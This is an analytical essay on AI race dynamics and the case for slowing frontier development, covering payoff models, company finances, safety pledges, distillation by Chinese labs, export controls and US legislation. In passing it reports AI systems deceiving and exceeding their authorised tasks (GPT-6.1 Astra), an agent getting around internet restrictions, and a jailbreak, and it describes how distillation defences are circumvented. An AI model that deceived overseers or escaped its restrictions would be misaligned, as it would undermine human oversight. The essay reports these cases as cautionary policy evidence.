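Inspection alone is not enough when the damage is $2 billion, because A would race even if it were certain that B had slowed. Inspection can still help if the companies face the same choice every year. A gains $2 billion in the year it cheats, but if B notices and starts racing too, A loses $4 billion in every later year. That threat does not deter A if it expects a single year's lead to decide the race permanently, as some people expect to happen with recursive self-improvement.

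A penalty works even if nobody becomes more worried about AI. It has to exceed $6 billion to make slowing down the better choice whatever B does, or $12 billion if inspectors catch only half of the cheats.

### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

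The teams differ in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
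| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, because the best team has a smaller lead and so less room to take precautions. Lower enmity between teams greatly reduces the danger. Halving it cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams with no information.

Knowing about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting safety only slightly improves its chance of winning and makes its own victory more dangerous. But with some other parameter values, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, though teams that know neither are still the safest.

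This seems to count against OpenAI's decision to publish how its pretraining has progressed, which it did despite the competitive sensitivity, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability. Knowing that a rival is keeping a safety promise is different, and in the payoff tables it can persuade a company to slow down.

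The model also assumes a single race with one winner. In practice, AI companies sell each AI system they develop during the race, and the company in second place can earn billions, so losing is less bad than the model assumes. The exception would be if the first company to automate its research gains a growing lead over the others.

### Losses, contracts and shares

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. A year at that rate would use up about $44 billion of investors' money, which they will keep providing only if they expect much larger revenue later.

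Long-term contracts make it harder for a company to slow down. In December 2025, Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that OpenAI might be unable to pay for the computing contracts it had signed if rivals kept taking its customers. A company in that position can't simply stop growing for a year, because it would still owe the payments.

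Commercial pressure doesn't always push a company towards the frontier, though. Altman responded to Google that month with a "code red", telling staff to leave side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. He wanted more training on users' one-click feedback, which had increased use of the product but also helped make an earlier model sycophantic. Some researchers would rather have worked on artificial general intelligence. So competition may have slowed OpenAI's most ambitious research a little while making its product less safe.

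Investors also pay in advance for growth. Suppose they expect a company's revenue to double every year for three years, and they value the company in proportion to its revenue at the end of that period. A slowdown that delays this growth by a year would halve the company's value, even if its revenue never fell. A six-week delay would reduce the value by about 8%.

Anthropic's shares rose after it publicised a training delay, but that doesn't show that investors like slowdowns. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It had warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. When Amodei publicised the six-week delay on 30 November, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic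 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported. But investors had known about a delay since October, and Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds were also due to buy the shares that day.

A stock market listing can even make it easier for a company to slow down. The money Anthropic raised in its listing would cover losses as large as OpenAI's for nearly two years. But once a company is listed, its executives see investors' reactions to their decisions in the share price every day. Anthropic's shares had already fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before Amodei's essay.

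Many employees own shares too. A slowdown that lowers the share price cuts the pay of the people carrying it out, and the best of them can move to a faster rival. Rodriguez (2026), of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says a company that holds back can lose researchers as well as customers and investors. Yet many employees want a slower pace, as the letter of July 2026 showed, and caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, according to the excerpts in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz thinks this works but worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

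### Raising the next round

Young companies are less able to slow down. Hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), but a frontier model costs several billion dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. A new laboratory that wants to reach the frontier therefore has to raise money repeatedly, and impressive results are the easiest way to persuade investors. Early success brings money, customers and talented staff, which make further success more likely.

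Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its purpose, and it raised $124 million that year. By 2023 it was seeking up to $5 billion. TechCrunch reported that the company promised investors a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and warned that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch. The founders may have cared about safety as much as ever, but they still had to raise money by promising faster progress.

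Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, tried to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Some investors will therefore fund years of research without a product, at least if the founder is well known. This arrangement removes the pressure to release models early, but the company is still under pressure to build superintelligence because that is what its investors are funding.

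### Promises that depend on rivals

If companies are in the middle range of the payoff table, we would expect them to make conditional promises, and they have. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and tell the public, and its safeguards would have to stay stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far standards could fall, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

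In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep.

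Anthropic gave up a binding promise to pause in February, which is good evidence that competition weakens promises. It is weaker evidence about how companies act, because from then until June Anthropic held back its model Mythos without being bound to. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models in 2026 are the best test so far of whether a leading company will slow down alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the events of that summer, and press reports cover the rest.

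| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July and August | After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restricts the use of models in its research clusters and stops reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra may have critical cyberattack abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
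| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra to selected customers |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after an agent gets around internet restrictions and queries a public chatbot |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but published no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. If a company leads its rivals by three months, a two-week pause uses up about 15% of that lead.

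No rival stopped in response to OpenAI's pauses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the week OpenAI paused training again. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the September pause had hurt the company competitively. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they also said it showed how hard such decisions are when a company doesn't know whether its rivals apply similar standards.

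OpenAI's pause shows that it does not always race regardless of what its rivals do. It most likely paused because the Hugging Face attack made it expect more damage, including to itself. A second attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and much of that harm would have fallen on OpenAI alone.

The shelved model is weaker evidence of restraint, because customers also dislike the faults that led OpenAI to shelve it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz) reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base. GPT-6 Astra, a better product, went on sale despite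 its testers' doubts.

This evidence suggests that companies will pause for a few weeks when a model misbehaves or exposes them to blame. Pausing is harder when a model behaves well and would sell well but brings the industry closer to something dangerous. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is the closest example of a pause in that situation, since Amodei says no incident prompted it.

Anthropic has accepted a 14-day waiting period on its own, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier company, four to six times as long. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition matters. Some of it may reflect caution about an untested rule, but much of it is probably due to the disadvantage Anthropic would face if it waited longer and its rivals did not.

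### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's waiting period or its training delay for themselves. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who stay at the company with roughly an employee's access and check its training and safeguards. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

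METR's first findings at Anthropic were awkward for the company because they showed AI speeding up its research considerably. That suggests the evaluators had real access and some independence. But when access is voluntary, the company can end it, and evaluators can report a broken promise but can't stop it. Every important rival also needs evaluators. If company A has them and company B doesn't, B learns that A has slowed while A learns nothing about B.

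### Do the leaders just want a cartel?

Many people suspect that the companies have other reasons to want a slowdown, such as cost. Less research would leave more chips for paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that in the week news emerged of Altman telling staff OpenAI might slow down, the company also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute.

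The payoff tables omit the research costs that companies would save by slowing down together. If each company saved $3 billion this way, both would want a joint slowdown even if racing carried no risk. Leading companies' support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that they are sincere. Delays that a company accepts alone are stronger evidence, because a rival can take advantage of them.

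Amodei argues that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express. For example, they could check whether Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and whether more than 100 other employees are following, as it says. They could also check whether compute taken from research goes to safety or to customers. They couldn't know executives' motives, and they might never learn of a private understanding about prices. But a slowdown can make people safer even if it also makes money, so how the companies use the time and chips matters more than why they wanted them.

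The other suspicion is that leaders want rules that keep new companies out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, said that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. The worry has some basis. A hypothetical audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.05% of OpenAI's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

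Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. Such an exemption would protect a company like Argil, which builds a video product, but not a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic. For that start-up, the billions needed for training are a much higher barrier than an audit. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would help it by giving it time to close the gap. Rules could hurt newcomers if they also bound companies well behind the frontier, or set each company's limit according to its current size.

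### What competition law allows

Any company may slow down by itself, but an agreement between rivals to do so is legally risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by their effect on competition. Nobody has tested how a court would treat an agreement to build less capable AI.

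Carmakers provide the nearest precedents for an agreement between companies to slow down. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American manufacturers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would hold back a technology that might harm people rather than one that protected them, but that difference may not be much of a defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

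Shared safety tests carry less legal risk for AI companies than shared limits on capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If the body publishes tests and each company decides for itself what to do with the results, the legal risk is fairly low. A court could see the shared capability limits that Pachocki proposed as an agreement between rivals to limit the quality of their products. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

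*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers are told and pause related work too. They could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign contracts with each other, or each hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails. Contracts create the clearest legal problem, and sharing an auditor doesn't remove it if the companies have agreed on the consequences.

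A law that requires every company to pause avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it aren't agreeing with each other to pause. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. Since 1961, American courts have generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the companies hope to damage their competitors.

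## Would a slowdown in the United States let China take the lead?

A law that slows every American frontier company would stop them from fearing that they'll fall behind each other, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei conceded that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because after that a Chinese project that hadn't slowed would pull ahead. President Trump objected to the September 2026 proposals on similar grounds. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

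If American companies have a seven-month lead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies keep their current pace, Chinese companies would catch up in 14 months. But Chinese companies might not keep that pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

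### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual measure of the American lead is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, estimates that this gap averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 vary more. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, to be four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two or three months in the spring. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested the gap might grow to nine months.

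Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases one and widens when an American company does. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Results also depend on the test. Moonshot considered K3 comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

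Release dates also understate the American lead, by about two months in ChinaTalk's estimate, because Chinese companies tend to release their best models sooner after building them than American companies do.

### What Chinese developers get from American ones

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and spends far less energy to keep the same pace. The best-documented way they follow American companies is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies in five months.

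American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model searches for solutions by trial and error. Distillation saves compute because a rival can train on those solutions and skip much of the search. In one experiment with DeepSeek's own models, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

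Chinese developers gain from American work in several other ways:

- American laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and training tasks, which suppliers often sell far more cheaply some months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that being months behind can therefore reflect when a company gets access to data, rather than worse research.
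- Once one company shows that a method works, others know it is worth trying. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).
- Hackers working for a government can steal a finished model. IFP says AI companies can't currently prevent this.
- Chinese companies use American chips. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it reached through cloud services.

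According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

The 13-month figure is plausible. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, so a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of slightly more than a year. The figure for distillation is harder to check. Recovering half the lead is equivalent to having four times as much compute, since 4 × 4 = 16. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also guessed that distillation is equivalent to having several times as much compute, though probably not ten times. But both estimates draw on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, so they aren't independent.

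If IFP is right, the 13-month figure matters more than the measured gap of six or seven months. Copying can bring a company close to the leader but not past it, because nobody can copy a model that hasn't been built. As American companies slowed, Chinese companies would gain less from copying and would need their own research to take the lead. The United States could then slow by up to 13 months before losing the lead. That is an upper limit, because companies that save money by copying can spend it on original research.

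### Holding models back for six months

ChinaTalk considers a rule that makes American companies wait an extra six months before releasing each new model. The companies would keep building at full speed, but Chinese developers would have only older American models to learn from. If following the Americans saves Chinese developers about six months, the rule would eliminate roughly all of that advantage.

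The table extends the example to other delays, on the assumption that Chinese models trail whatever their developers can copy by 6.5 months and that Chinese research alone would keep them within 13 months of the American frontier.

| Extra delay before release | Chinese lag behind unreleased US models | Chinese lag behind public US models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
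| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

A six-month delay leaves the lead in released models unchanged and nearly doubles the lead in unreleased models. Beyond about six and a half months, each extra month of delay shortens the lead in released models by a month.

These figures apply once the rule has been in force for about a year. At first the United States would seem to be losing, because American companies would release nothing new for six months while Chinese companies nearly caught up with the American models already on sale. The visible gap would fall to about two weeks before widening again, and a government would have to keep the rule in place through that period.

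### Slowing the research itself

A cut in research, unlike a release delay, reduces the lead. In the earlier example of a 15% compute cap, American companies reach rapid self-improvement after two years and nine months instead of two years. If Chinese companies stay seven months behind the original American schedule, they reach it after two years and seven months, two months before the Americans. If they are 13 months behind that schedule because there is less to copy, they reach it four months after the Americans.

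ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would erase a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect. But if a cap as strict as 15% delays American companies by a full year, as the AI Futures Project estimates, they finish only one month ahead even in the favourable case.

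Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought. Parrack thinks the United States' lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead in compute, which China would need years to close. The United States has about nine times China's compute. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which is the basis for the earlier figure of 1.9 times the research speed. So even if American companies used their whole research lead to work on safety and security, they could match the pace of Chinese research with only part of their compute.

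The United States could also put far more AI to work. Suppose China used half its compute for research and one American company matched that amount. The United States would then have 17 times as much compute left over as China, since (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17. That would be enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker. If four American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 14.

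Parrack also argues that a slowdown may set American companies back less than it seems to. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to pauses, a shelved release and failed training runs, and it had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. The time saved could well offset a delay of a few weeks, but it's hard to see how it would offset nine months. The argument about theft is stronger. If China can steal the best American model, the lead can disappear overnight however fast American companies work, and a slowdown gives them time to improve their security.

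### What if China pools its chips or gets more of them?

Parrack raises three objections to relying on compute: China might pool its chips when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

For the first two, the table shows how low a cap on one leading American company could go before its Chinese rival had more compute for capabilities research. It assumes the rival uses 64% of its compute for such research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. For pooling, it also assumes the American company has a quarter of US AI compute, an invented figure.

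| What China does | American company's compute advantage | Lowest cap that keeps research compute equal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.5 times | 18% |
| Pools all its compute | 2.25 times | 28% |
| Doubles its compute | 1.75 times | 37% |
| Pools and doubles it | 1.1 times | 57% |

A company under a tighter cap could rely on its existing lead for a while, but the 15% cap is slightly too tight even if China does nothing new. With the 16-fold advantage that IFP uses, the cap could go down to 4%. How tight the cap can be therefore depends heavily on which companies one compares. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of compute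 at 77% and China's at 12%, or about six to one.

Pooling would take time, because Chinese companies compete with each other and don't all use the same kind of chip. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The American government could also respond by loosening the cap.

Export controls only partly limit China's access to AI computing power. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies have a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing it but only about a tenfold advantage in using it, because China also gets it through approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for suspected front companies, and cloud rental. IFP wants to close these channels to allow more time for managing the risks of automated research. It thinks an advantage well over 100-fold would add several months to the US lead, and that the lead could exceed two years in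 the best case if the government also curbed distillation.

Chip controls also make distillation less useful, because small models can't learn to do everything a large one can. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics exam, while a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

The main evidence against export controls is that the gap, according to Asia Society, shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening them. Distillation and rented chips could explain much of that, and there are early signs that closing these loopholes matters. After the Commerce Department restricted rentals to Chinese companies in the autumn of 2026, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases. Ho doubts that the gap will narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about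 later, when China may make more of its own chips. A slowdown that relies on export controls should probably happen within those two or three years.

The third objection, that the United States could lose its lead by accident, is the hardest to rule out. For instance, a Chinese company might keep a strong model secret. A compute cap is easier to reverse than a ban on building data centres, because companies keep their chips and can move them back to research. But they would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, which could be too late if Chinese AI were already improving itself rapidly.

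### If distillation stops working

American companies have recently made distillation much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk reports that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models fell from 54% to under 1%.

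Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that distillation from these second-hand conversations is harder to stop than direct attacks. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming ability, because a distiller can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and can run tests to check that the code works. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on this kind of work, which could also let AI automate AI research.

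If the new defences hold, the measured gap should gradually widen towards 13 months, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China too. On IFP's figures, the United States could still slow down by about the same amount in total. However, the lead would be visible in advance, so politicians wouldn't have to trust a calculation of what Chinese companies could do without help.

Blocking Chinese companies from distilling American models could also push them to innovate. In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a paraphrase of his argument that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass". Zhang accepted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind, which the company can tolerate because it earns money elsewhere. Hindustan Times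 reports that some Chinese researchers think recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers never build. If so, blocking distillation could help the United States for a year or two and then create a stronger rival.

Ho doubts that companies short of compute will out-innovate those with plenty. DeepSeek has found important ways to save compute, but testing new ideas takes compute too, and American companies can copy whatever Chinese ones publish. So far, ByteDance's decision is evidence that independence is expensive, and there is little evidence that it is worth the expense.

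### How far ahead is far enough?

Even a well-measured lead may not persuade anyone to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian of the Centre for the Governance of AI kept hearing that tighter export controls and less distillation would make the United States comfortable with a slowdown. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks the worry about China is more psychological than technical. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to a Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data, that they say will soon close the gap. Qian considers these advantages weak or irrelevant during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

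Events in 2026 fit Qian's account. In July, Sacks treated the success of Kimi K3 as a reason not to slow AI with excessive regulation, because China was close. In September, Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep the lead. Opponents of a slowdown can cite either a small lead or a large one as a reason to keep going. IFP expects a larger lead to make risk management easier to justify. That is reasonable if officials say beforehand how large a lead they need, because otherwise they can keep asking for a larger one.

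### How Beijing responded

In his September essay, Amodei called for slowing down while keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Beijing dismissed the campaign as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Martindale reported that within a week China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. China denies extracting capabilities from American models.

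Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning about AI-generated political rumours, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press. Chen named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of those concerns overlap with Amodei's, but Chen also worried about "hostile forces" using AI against China's political system. Chinese officials could easily see an American plan to slow down while denying China chips and models as a plan to stay ahead.

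## Could governments impose a slowdown or agree on one?

An American slowdown can outlast the country's lead over China only if China agrees to slow down too. Even a shorter slowdown needs a US government that wants it. In 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market within days, but the president rejected any attempt to slow the industry.

### What voters want

Two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. We can't infer much from this about which laws they would support, because someone can hold that view and still oppose a pause, or care more about the price of food.

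Politicians also care about how many people would change their vote over an issue. Suppose two thirds of voters want a slowdown but only 3% of them would change their vote over it, while 10% of the remaining third would vote against anyone who threatened their jobs or shares. With these invented figures, a politician who backs a slowdown gains votes from 2% of the electorate and loses votes from 3.3%.

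Data centres arouse stronger feelings, partly because people live next to them. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August 2026 politicians were talking about data centres much more than about the Hugging Face attack. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and the two worries merged. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appeared on the show of the conservative host Tucker Carlson. Senator Bernie Sanders helped persuade the left, which had long seen safety researchers as another part of Silicon Valley. This gave the cause supporters in both parties, but many joined because they dislike data centres or AI companies, and they may not care much about a waiting period or a compute cap. So far the coalition has produced bills but no federal law.

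### What Washington did in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on Tuesday 9 June, and it was offline by Friday. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod* that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter under export-control law restricting foreign access to the model. The apparent causes were a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic also withdrew a second model, and both returned on 1 July.

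So the government can act against a frontier model in three days without a new law. But the letter restricted who could use the model and left Anthropic free to train the next one. It also gave other companies no rule to follow, because officials had decided in private. One complaint was that Canadians lost access to the models while the chips used to make them could still reach China through loopholes.

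Hannover Messe's *Two News Items, One Lesson on Control* says the 19-day ban sped up Chinese work on models trained entirely on domestic chips, and cites LongCat 2.0 from the Chinese company Meituan. That seems unlikely for LongCat 2.0, which Meituan released in early July, less than a month after the letter. Meituan had almost certainly started training the model before the ban, which probably helped the model's marketing more than its development.

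In the same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare has described the result as licensing in practice, since the government had also used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Proper testing would take many more staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, has about $10 million, which is what OpenAI lost every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

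President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He said that existing laws already ban companies from creating dangerous technologies and punish them for the damage their products cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He also denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The threat of punishment deters harms that a company can pay for. But a company has no extra financial reason to avoid a disaster costing ten times what it owns rather than one costing exactly what it owns, because either would bankrupt it.

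Investors took the talk of a slowdown seriously, which gives a president who counts a rising stock market as a success a reason to dislike the idea. On the Monday after the essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, Intel's 6% and SoftBank's, a large OpenAI shareholder, 11%. One analyst, however, expected no material slowdown in growth, because existing models would keep serving customers.

One of two very different bills in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. By November Casar was calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which suggests that he doesn't expect the full ban to pass soon.

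The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a federal version of state transparency laws such as California's SB 53, with a new power to shut models down in an emergency. It wouldn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below a set level. A new Commerce Department official would enforce it, and if that official did nothing, the states couldn't step in, because the bill would permanently override their laws. Its sponsorship is evidence that some members of both parties want emergency powers, but not that they want slower AI progress. The president could veto either bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

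### Amodei's five rules

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
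4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
5. The government can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption of state laws. He wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined process rather than be "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes what happened to Fable 5.

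Most of this package would help the government find out what companies are doing. Only the waiting period and the power to block models would slow anyone down, and the waiting period would delay the main milestones by a few months at most. Lifland supports the assessments, the outside tests and the embedded evaluators, but thinks a slowdown long enough to make superintelligence safe would probably need an agreement with China.

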